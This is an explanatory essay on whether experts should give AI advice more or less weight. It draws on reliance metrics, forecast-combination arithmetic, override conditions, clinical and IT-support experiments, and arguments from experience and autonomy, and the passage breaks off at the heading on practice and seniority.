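# Should experts rely more or less on AI advice? Expertise, reliance and autonomy

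## What it means for an expert to rely on AI advice

AI advice is a recommendation, estimate or answer that an AI system gives and a person is free to accept or reject. Radiologists get it when they read scans, and judges, financial analysts and other skilled people now get it on decisions they used to make without it. People disagree about how a person's skill should affect their reliance on AI advice.

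According to the argument from experience, years of practice teach people to tell good advice from bad, so experts are less likely than novices to make a mistake by following AI advice and can safely rely on it more. According to the argument from autonomy, everyone, whatever their skill, deserves equal respect as someone who governs their own beliefs and actions (philosophers call this recognition respect). This respect limits what anyone, including experts, should hand over to an AI system.

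In German breast cancer screening, for example, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. At 12 sites, between July 2021 and February 2023, they could choose to use software called Vara MG. If a radiologist judges the images unsuspicious but the software has rated them highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked, and the radiologist has to look again and accept or reject it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the software's maker, report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations among 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, just under half, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

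The radiologist is the expert, someone with more skill in a field than most people, and the woman is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. To rely on advice is to let it settle or shift the decision. The radiologist relies on the advice by accepting the alert and overrides it by rejecting the alert. Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so one can occur without the other. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that trust guides the intention to rely. The wish to save time or avoid risk also guides it. A radiologist with little faith in the software might still accept an alert, because a wrong rejection could leave a cancer untreated, while an acceptance leads at first only to a conference with colleagues.

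In practice, experts can also seek more information before accepting or rejecting AI advice, an option most experiments leave out. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* reports that cardiologists most often said they would order further investigations if an AI system contradicted their reading.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to measure reliance is an experiment that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision and need have nothing to do with a court. The judge gives a first estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. From the three numbers researchers calculate the weight of advice:

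weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km, and revises the estimate to 450 km. The estimate moved 50 of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 50/100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

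The weight cannot be calculated if the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula's denominator is then zero. If the two are very close, a trivial revision produces an enormous weight. Researchers usually reduce values above 1 to 1 and score a move away from the advice as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that scoring these moves as 0 biases the results towards finding that people take advice.

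Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 people and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The average rose to 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested high quality and fell to 0.32 when it suggested low quality. People seem to give AI advice a similar weight. In a forecasting task in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI system and 0.44 for a human expert.

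These findings don't show how experts behave, because Bailey and colleagues did not analyse the judges' expertise. They also don't show how much weight people ought to give advice, which depends on how accurate the judge and adviser each are. An average can also mislead about what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an old warning that a mean weight of 0.5 can look like compromise even when half the group ignores the advice and the other half adopts it entirely.

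### Four outcomes

Many expert decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the radiologist refers the woman for further assessment. For these, researchers keep the three steps but count how often people switch their answer. Some studies, such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), also ask people to rate their confidence before and after the advice. The advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or override it, so a yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes.

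Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four. They asked 240 people, none of them car dealers or appraisers, whether used-car prices were reasonable, and gave them AI advice designed to be right 75% of the time. The table shows the results, as shares of all decisions, for the group that saw only the AI system's overall verdict.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
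|---|---|---|
| Person follows | Right decision: 50.8% | Over-reliance: 14.1% |
| Person overrides | Under-reliance: 24.2% | Right decision: 10.9% |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The group relied appropriately in 61.8% of decisions, but would have reached 75% by following the advice every time.

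These participants saw the advice from the start, so some who followed it would have given the same answer alone. Recording each person's judgment before showing the advice solves part of the problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) then uses two rates: how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI system was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the system was wrong. Both would ideally be 1. The rates exclude cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because no one can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

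Experts who initially agree with an AI system sometimes still change their answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments and initially disagreed with the AI system in 499. They accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of these disagreements and were right in 95.9% of those cases, compared with only 31.7% when they rejected it. But of the 46 correct diagnoses that clinicians abandoned for wrong ones, 33 had initially matched the AI system's diagnosis.

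*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines over-reliance as following AI advice more often than a rational decision-maker would. Following a single wrong recommendation for good reasons therefore does not count. This seems the fairer way to judge a person, who cannot know in advance which advice is wrong, but the case-by-case definition is better for counting the harm.

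Automation bias and algorithm aversion describe tendencies rather than outcomes. Automation bias means following an automated cue despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice that one would accept from a person, or rejecting it despite knowing that the algorithm does better. A radiologist who wrongly rejects one alert after comparing the marked region with an earlier scan has under-relied on the advice but has not shown algorithm aversion.

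### What "rely more" can mean

The claim that experts can rely more on AI advice could mean that they should give it more weight on average, that they should follow it more often, that they are better justified when they do follow it, or that they may follow it without checking. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A person can follow advice more often without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI system is right two times in three and a person follows it two times in three, the person's accuracy on a yes-or-no question could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. It is 100% if the person overrides exactly the wrong recommendations, and 33.3% if they override only right ones. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations and separate verdicts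 on the photographs and the specifications in the used-car experiment, people followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). Their accuracy rose to 66.9%, mostly because they followed the advice more and it was usually right.

Experts who follow AI advice less can also have better reasons for how they rely on it. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists described learning over time where their software tends to err and rechecking those findings more carefully. This is an example of the argument from experience, although it rests on the radiologists' own accounts. Yet the paper also reports that the most experienced radiologists used AI mainly for confirmation, while less experienced ones relied on it more readily.

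Whether an expert may skip checking the AI's advice is a separate question. The German software also tags images as "normal" when it rates them highly unsuspicious. Radiologists still read all of these, and 20 of the women with such images in the AI group turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the tagged images, the cancer detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. Someone who accepts that figure can still ask whether a radiologist may sign off images that no person has looked at.

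The two sides often address different questions. The argument from experience is mainly about justification, but its defenders tend to conclude, without further argument, that experts should give AI advice more weight or check it less. The argument from autonomy is mostly about permission, and can be compatible with an expert giving the advice a weight of 0.9 after thinking the case through. So an expert could be better justified than a novice in following AI advice and still have no special permission to follow it blindly.

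### Who counts as an expert

To test the argument from experience, researchers first have to identify the experts. They use years of work, seniority, test scores or self-ratings. Self-rating is easy and very common. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that most user studies in its field measure expertise only this way, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes the same use of self-ratings for people's skill with AI systems, which is different from skill in their own field.

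An experiment on personal finance shows how using self-ratings to identify experts can affect a result. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) classed as experts the 30% or so of their 455 participants who rated their own financial skill highest. Among people who received advice on every task, these experts switched to the recommended option 38.2% of the time and everyone else 73.4%. This gap doesn't establish that experts relied too little on the advice, because each task had two good options and the AI system recommended the other good one to anybody who had already chosen well. Those participants lost nothing by keeping their original choice. The result shows that people who feel expert switch less, but leaves open whether the same is true of people who are actually skilled.

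People can feel expert without being expert. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) had 123 life scientists and health professionals rate themselves and each other, then answer factual questions from their own fields. Self-ratings and peer ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85), sometimes after introductions of about a minute. But peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, and the correlation between the two was not statistically significant in any of the six workshops. I would not conclude that there is no link, because each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, and most of the correlations were in the expected direction.

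Seniority and years of experience are also imperfect measures of expertise. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists of different training grades in a Singapore hospital. Without AI, consultants classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly, senior residents 76.1% and junior residents 75.8%, so consultants were about six percentage points more accurate than senior residents, who barely differed from junior residents. In wound care, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that accurate diagnosis was associated with formal qualifications and confidence, but not with years of work.

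Some researchers combine several measures of expertise into one score, which can then partly measure the reliance it is meant to explain. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) uses a score that combines years of experience, frequency of practice, confidence and how often people already use AI for the task. The score correlates at 0.48 with willingness to delegate to AI, but this may be partly because people who use AI a lot are comfortable with it.

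Testing whether an expert's skill predicts how much they gain from AI advice requires measuring skill and improvement on separate cases. A radiologist who has bad luck with a set of scans will probably do better on the same scans the next time, with or without help, and so will seem both weak and much improved by AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found this pattern among 140 radiologists, but it disappeared when they used separate sets of cases. After that correction, neither tested skill nor years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI reliably predicted whose accuracy would improve with AI assistance.

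The measures of expertise give different results because they track different things. Years of experience show how much exposure someone has had, but people learn most from exposure when feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters. A radiologist who wrongly rejects an alert may not find out for months, if ever. Rank reflects what an institution rewards, self-rating reflects confidence, and a test covers only the tasks it includes.

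### Whose autonomy, and which kind

The argument from autonomy is also ambiguous, because a decision made with AI advice involves the autonomy of at least two people. The German radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, while the women did not know, when the images were taken, which group they would be in. A radiologist's freedom to reject an alert protects the radiologist's autonomy but does not by itself protect the woman's. She may care more about getting an accurate reading and having a say over a biopsy than about whether the radiologist or the software spotted the shadow on the image.

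Philosophers also distinguish two dimensions of autonomy, agency and authenticity. Agency is the effective capacity to make choices and carry them out, which requires real options. Authenticity is a matter of whether the beliefs, values and motives behind those choices are a person's own, rather than the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. If a hospital required its radiologists to accept every alert from its software, they would lose their agency in that decision, though their views about the images might not change. A radiologist who may reject any alert, but who after years with the software has come to find whatever it marks suspicious, still has agency. It is harder to say whether the judgment is still the radiologist's own, and a guaranteed right to override the software would not answer that question.

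## How much weight AI advice should get

How much weight people should give advice depends on their own accuracy, the adviser's accuracy and how often the two make the same mistakes. For numerical estimates, the best weight for advice falls as a person's skill rises. For yes-or-no decisions, the result depends on which recommendations a person overrides. As AI systems get more accurate, it becomes harder to improve on their recommendations by overriding them.

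### Numerical estimates

Suppose a human and an AI system each estimate what a house will sell for. Both are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many houses. The standard deviation of the errors, which measures their typical size, is h for the human and a for the AI system. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

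If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate is (1 − w) times their own estimate plus w times the AI system's. Its error is the same mixture of the two errors, so its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. At that point its slope with respect to w is zero, so (1 − w)h² − (1 − 2w)rha = wa². Solving for w gives

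w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

Bates and Granger published this method for combining pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). With the best weight, the combined estimate's error variance is no greater than the better forecast's.

If the AI system's typical error is $10,000 (a = 10) and its errors are unrelated to the person's (r = 0), a novice with a typical error of $20,000 should give the advice a weight of 400/500, or 0.8. An expert with a typical error of $10,000 should give it 100/200, or 0.5, and a better expert with a typical error of $5,000 should give it only 0.2. So if "rely more" means giving advice more weight, greater skill is a reason to rely less, contrary to the argument from experience.

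At the best weights, the advice reduces the novice's typical error from $20,000 to about $8,900 and the first expert's from $10,000 to about $7,100. The novice does slightly better than the AI system alone because the novice's own estimate, though poor, contains some independent information.

If both instead gave the advice a weight of 0.39, the average that Bailey and colleagues found, the expert would lose almost no accuracy, with a typical error of about $7,200. The novice's typical error would be about $12,800, which is worse than simply adopting the AI system's estimate. Giving advice less than half the weight therefore reduces accuracy much more for someone much less accurate than the adviser than for someone equally accurate.

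The best weight also changes when the AI system improves. If its typical error falls to $2,000, the expert with a typical error of $10,000 should give it a weight of 0.96. An expert who kept the old weight of 0.5 would have a typical error of about $5,100, more than twice the AI system's.

In practice, few people know h, a and r well enough to use the formula precisely. Estimating the weights from past cases is especially unreliable when the two sets of forecasts are similar, as *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) points out. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. If one is worse than the other, the best weights can change a lot.

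### Yes-or-no decisions

When a person and an AI system disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether to refer a woman for a biopsy, they cannot compromise by averaging their answers. If the person has no idea which recommendations are doubtful, the answer should always come from whichever of the two is more accurate overall. Weitzner (2024) models a workplace like this in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*. Workers who are less accurate than the algorithm serve their firm best by always reporting its forecast, and more accurate workers do so by always reporting their own.

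People can do better than that if they can tell which recommendations to doubt. Suppose the AI system is right in a share p of cases. The user overrides a share c of its errors and a share f of its correct answers. The user is then right when they follow correct advice, which happens in p(1 − f) of cases, and when they override wrong advice, which happens in (1 − p)c of cases:

accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

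The AI system alone has an accuracy of p. The user beats it only if the errors they correct, (1 − p)c, outnumber the right answers they spoil, pf. Rearranged, the condition is

c/f > p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.90, the AI system gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so the user has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. The table applies the formula to an imaginary novice and an imaginary expert.

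| | AI alone | Overrides wrong advice (c) | Overrides right advice (f) | Accuracy with advice | Follows advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 30% | 10% | 84% | 88% |
| Expert | 90% | 60% | 5% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Novice | 99% | 30% | 10% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| Expert | 99% | 60% | 5% | 94.65% | 94.45% |

With the 90% system, the expert outperforms the AI working alone, but the novice does not. The expert also follows the advice slightly more often than the novice (by 1.5 percentage points), because most of the advice is right and the expert rejects less of it by mistake. In this sense the argument from experience can hold, since greater skill can go with more frequent reliance. Experiments are needed to show whether real experts override AI advice this well.

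With the 99% system, the same expert is right in 94.65% of cases, more than four percentage points below the AI alone. The expert recognises errors as well as before, but there are far fewer errors to catch and more right answers to override by mistake. About 57% of the expert's overrides were correct with the 90% system, but only about 11% are correct with the 99% system. To beat the 99% system while still catching 60% of its errors, the expert would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 165 of its right answers, down from one in 20.

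So an expert's record of useful overrides with one system is a poor reason to override its more accurate successor at the same rate. The calculation assumes that c and f stay the same, and they might not. A better system's remaining errors could be subtle ones that experts miss too, or strange ones that any expert would notice. Experts could also override only when they object strongly. They would spoil fewer right answers but also catch fewer errors, so they would gain only if their strong objections were much more reliable than their weak ones.

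Untrained people can fall far short of the condition even with a mediocre system. In the used-car experiment, the AI system was right 75% of the time, so c/f had to exceed 3. Across all four versions of the advice, Mishra and colleagues found that participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides created more than twice as many errors as they corrected. They overrode about 28% of the right advice (f) and about 39% of the wrong advice (c), a ratio of only 1.4.

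If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, c equals f, and every override lowers their expected accuracy as long as the AI system is right more than half the time. Schoeffer et al. note in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that such people would become more accurate by following the advice more, even blindly.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes are often worse than others. Suppose the software rates a mammogram as unsuspicious and the radiologist refers the woman anyway. If the radiologist is right, a cancer gets treated earlier, and if not, the woman has unnecessary tests. The expert in the table, whose c/f is 12, would do more good than harm by overriding the 99% system if catching an error were worth at least about eight times as much as avoiding a needless override. A radiologist who wants to dismiss an alert needs a much stronger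 reason, because a mistaken override could leave a cancer untreated, while a correct one spares the woman further tests. This helps explain why it can be sensible for German radiologists to accept alerts even though fewer than one in five of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer.

### The broken-leg case

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, gave an example of when to override a formula. The formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction, however accurate the formula usually is, because it has no variable for broken legs.

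The override condition explains why. The ratio c/f is how many times as often a person objects to wrong advice as to right advice, so it measures how strong an objection is as evidence. Before the expert in the table looks at a case, the odds are 99 to 1 that the 99% system is right. The expert's typical objection is 12 times as common when the advice is wrong, which reduces the odds to 99 to 12, still about 8 to 1 in favour of the advice. A broken leg is much stronger evidence because it is almost never present when a prediction that someone will go out is correct, so it outweighs even a very good record.

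A fact justifies overriding an AI system's advice only if it is both decisive and missing from the system's information. For example, a radiologist might know that a mark on an image is a scar from an operation that isn't in the software's data. If the software already takes the operation into account, overriding its advice for that reason would count the same fact twice. AI systems that combine images, records and test results leave fewer such facts for the expert to add, although no system can use a fact that nobody has recorded.

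Many facts seem decisive when they are not. A judge may think a defendant's remorse or family situation justifies overriding the algorithm, when it is only weak evidence about whether the defendant will reoffend. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges evidently have useful information or skill that the algorithm lacks. A blanket rule against overrides would prevent those judges from using it, but most judges in the study would have made better predictions under such a rule.

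### Shared errors

A second opinion is worth less if it contains the same mistakes as the first. In the house-price example, a correlation of 0.5 between the novice's errors and the AI system's raises the best weight for the novice to put on the AI system's estimate from 0.8 to 1. The novice should then adopt that estimate completely, because their own adds nothing useful. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) shows that, with weights between 0 and 1, a combined estimate is more accurate than both individual estimates only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For the novice, that limit is 10/20, or 0.5.

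For the expert who is as accurate as the AI, the best weight on AI advice is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, but the advice helps less as the correlation rises. With unrelated errors, the expert's typical error falls from $10,000 to $7,100. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about $9,500.

Shared errors also limit how accurate an expert with AI advice can be on yes-or-no questions. If an expert and an AI system are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. An expert who always knew which to believe would be right 99% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the maximum drops to 94.5%. An expert who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right 90% of the time in both situations. A second opinion therefore improves accuracy only if the expert and the AI sometimes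 disagree and the expert has some idea which is right.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, model rules that combine two parties' answers and levels of confidence. In their model, no such rule can beat the more accurate party once the correlation between the parties' errors passes a certain threshold. One of their examples has two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and their errors correlate at 0.80, they probably cannot improve on 75% by combining their answers, but they can if the correlation is 0.40. These numbers are only illustrative, because the threshold formula is an approximation for judges who do little better than chance. The result also doesn't apply to discussions in which the parties reach an answer that neither had at the start.

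Experts might share more errors with an AI system than novices do. As Weitzner points out, developers often use experts' judgments as the correct answers when they train a system. The system may therefore learn the experts' mistakes too, and its agreement with an expert is then weaker evidence that the expert is right than it seems.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the cases an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too. It reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. When one person disagreed with the AI system, the researchers looked at what a second person had decided without seeing the AI system's answer. The second person sided with the AI system in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, but sided against it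 in only 47% of those in which it was wrong.

Developers can sometimes make an AI system's errors differ from its users'. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested three simulated AI systems that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Volunteers watched clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. They were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject many of the AI's false alarms. The most useful system was therefore one that missed few stalls but raised more false alarms, which overall accuracy alone would not have shown.

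### People, AI systems and both together

Experiments have varied widely in whether people with AI advice do better than the AI system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

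The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI system did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Whether the participants were experts or laypeople had no significant effect. This fits the arithmetic, which depends only on a person's accuracy relative to the AI system.

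Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with three tasks from one earlier experiment. Two of the tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI system was right 73% of the time on each. People alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. With advice, they reached 69% on the reviews, below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds. If people's errors on the birds were unrelated to the AI system's, both would have been wrong in about 5% of cases, so even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have reached only about 95%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI system. This is plausible, but it is also harder for people with advice to come out ahead when the AI system is better than they are, because they then have to beat a score higher than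 their own.

These experiments used older AI systems, and many tested narrow tasks. More recent experiments have used large language models, which can answer open-ended questions. The table compares three of these recent experiments.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult kidney cases (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*) | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
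| General medical cases (Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Question answering (*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026)) | Just over a third | Just over half (an AI system picked at random) | 81.7% |

In the kidney trial, 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, wrote down up to three possible diagnoses for each case. Those in the AI group then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But when the clinicians were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in only 85 of 178 cases. They fell short because they relied on GPT-5 too little, and better protection against wrong advice would have helped them very little. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit by experience, though the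 trial was too small to rule one out.

In a trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors came closer to the AI system's own level. The 70 doctors worked with a version of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis. The doctors did clearly better than with the usual reference tools, and the difference from the AI alone was not statistically significant. But the AI system's score came from only 30 responses, and the paper reports it as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. An earlier trial with similar cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit. Doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the model alone beat both groups by 16 percentage points.

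People who are much weaker than an AI system can still add something. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people answered questions in teams with AI systems and could adopt an AI answer or give their own. The teams were right more often than someone who picked the best AI system for each question with hindsight, which would have given the right answer only about three quarters of the time. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers, and people who kept control often revised their own answer with material from the AI systems. The bare override formula leaves out this kind of gain because it allows only a choice between the person's answer and one recommendation.

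*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result in law. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and reviewers check whether the case meets a list of legal requirements. The AI system did better than unassisted reviewers on every requirement, yet reviewers who used it generally did better still. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations. One possible reason is that a reviewer can check a specific legal requirement more easily than a doctor can check a diagnosis.

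Following the AI system more would have helped in many other cases. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, AI systems were right 77% of the time overall, and people initially disagreed with them in about a third of cases. The AI system was right in roughly 62% of these disagreements. People switched to its answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. They therefore ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, ten percentage points less than if they had always switched. Less accurate people had more to gain from switching but were not systematically more willing to do so.

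Even so, advice can narrow the gap between experts and novices, as the house-price example predicts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed five rare blood diseases. Senior blood specialists did significantly better than doctors from other fields at first, but the differences between the groups were no longer significant after everyone had seen a language model's suggestions. Each group had only seven doctors, so this doesn't show that the groups had become equally good.

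Most of these trials used written cases, which leave out much of what makes clinical work difficult. Results with real patients have been weaker. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the model's help, but the difference was not significant. The trial did not test the model alone.

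In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors then saw the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, but on average their plans did not come significantly closer to the doctors' decisions. They were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation that matched the doctors' decisions than one that did not.

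## Whether experience helps people judge AI advice

The argument from experience, which holds that experts can tell good AI advice from bad better than novices can, has three steps:

1. Years of work in a field teach people its context and give them tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to put into rules.
2. This knowledge lets them notice when an algorithm has made a mistake.
3. People who can notice the mistakes can use the rest of the advice with more confidence, so they gain more from it.

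Any of these steps can fail. People can do a job for decades without learning much if they rarely find out whether they were right. An algorithm can make mistakes that even a knowledgeable person would miss. And someone who catches many mistakes may also reject so much good advice that they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

*Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) reviews research that gives some support to the first two steps. Experienced radiologists notice subtle cues in X-rays that less experienced ones cannot see, and native speakers can often correct a machine translation because a word feels wrong to them. In an earlier experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, people new to patents used an algorithmic tool to search for earlier inventions, and only those with access to patent examiners' knowledge could make good use of its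 output. The experiment shows the value of knowing the field, but the participants borrowed that knowledge instead of acquiring it over years.

### An experiment with IT support workers

Allen and Choudhury tested whether experienced workers gain more from an algorithm. They expected workers' skill at judging and using its advice to grow quickly in the first years of a job and then level off. But earlier research had found that experts are more averse to algorithmic advice. If skill matters more at first and aversion matters more later, the benefit of an algorithm should rise with experience and then fall.

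The experiment took place at a large Indian technology company whose IT staff resolve "help tickets", such as requests to reset a password or fix a security problem. The company has more than 7,000 runbooks, or sets of instructions for recurring problems, and staff can spend half an hour finding the right one. A new tool, trained on more than a million past tickets, listed the runbooks whose text best matched a ticket. The worker chose one and checked details such as the server address, then the tool carried out the instructions. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

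Of the 154 workers who volunteered, 153 took part. After an hour of training, each had four hours to resolve eight tickets. In most cases these were two versions each of four problems, differing in small details such as the user ID, and the worker had to solve one version by hand and the other with the tool. This let Allen and Choudhury compare each worker's results on the same problems with and without the tool.

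Overall, the tool made almost no difference. Workers resolved 70.3% of tickets with it and 68.0% by hand. But its effect varied greatly with experience. The table shows the estimated effect on the share of tickets resolved, in percentage points.

| Years of IT experience | All tickets | Only tickets the worker had not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 | −29 |
| 4 to 6 | +16 | −1 (not significant) |
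| 7 to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| 10 or more | −5 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |

Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The most experienced did about as well either way. The least experienced did much worse with it, which Allen and Choudhury had not expected.

The right-hand column excludes tickets that a worker had already seen in the other format, in case the first attempt made the second easier. These estimates are less precise because they use only about half the tickets and compare different workers with each other. The benefit for workers with four to six years of experience disappears, so the evidence of a benefit is strongest for those with seven to nine years.

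In the tool's logs, workers rejected too much good advice. They rejected a correct top suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and a wrong one on 3.6%. They therefore overrode about 37% of the wrong suggestions and 16% of the correct ones, a ratio of 2.3. For a tool this accurate, the override condition requires a ratio above 9. Workers chose the right runbook for 79.6% of tickets, but would have been right on 90.2% if they had always taken the top suggestion.

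When workers rejected correct advice, 79% of the time they chose no runbook and "released" the ticket, leaving it for someone to resolve by hand later. Both the least and the most experienced workers often did this, but apparently for different reasons. The least experienced tended to release harder tickets, which took their colleagues nine minutes longer on average than the tickets they attempted themselves. The most experienced released easy and hard tickets alike. When workers did attempt a ticket with the tool, those with more experience were more likely to resolve it, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance in one of the main analyses. These patterns suggest that workers' ability keeps growing with experience, but that the most experienced often don't use it because they reject the advice before trying it.

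Interview findings were similar. Inexperienced workers said they released tickets because they did not know enough to judge the suggestions. They thought doing the job by hand would be easier than fixing it later if the tool got it wrong. Experienced workers were more likely to recognise a runbook, but a short label such as "Start AWS Cluster" gave them too little information about what the tool would do. They also knew how the company's systems depended on one another, and felt they would be held responsible if a key server went down.

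"Aversion" may therefore be an unfair name for some of this caution. If a mistaken runbook can stop a server that many people need, a senior worker may be right to insist on knowing what the runbook will do, even if the suggestion is probably correct. The experiment also counted every released ticket as unresolved, although in normal work an experienced person could still resolve it by hand and would lose only time. Allen and Choudhury could not tell whether these workers distrusted the tool's choice of runbook or its ability to carry out the instructions.

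The experiment has other limits. Allen and Choudhury could not assign years of experience at random, so experienced workers may have differed from the others in other ways, such as age. The company also gave different sets of tickets to its three levels of staff, which overlap in experience but run from beginners to people with 15 years in IT. Differences between the tickets could therefore look like effects of experience. However, the tool was about equally accurate on all three sets, and the upside-down U also appeared among the middle level alone. All the workers were aged between 23 and 35, so the results may not apply to people with several decades of experience.

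### Practice and seniority

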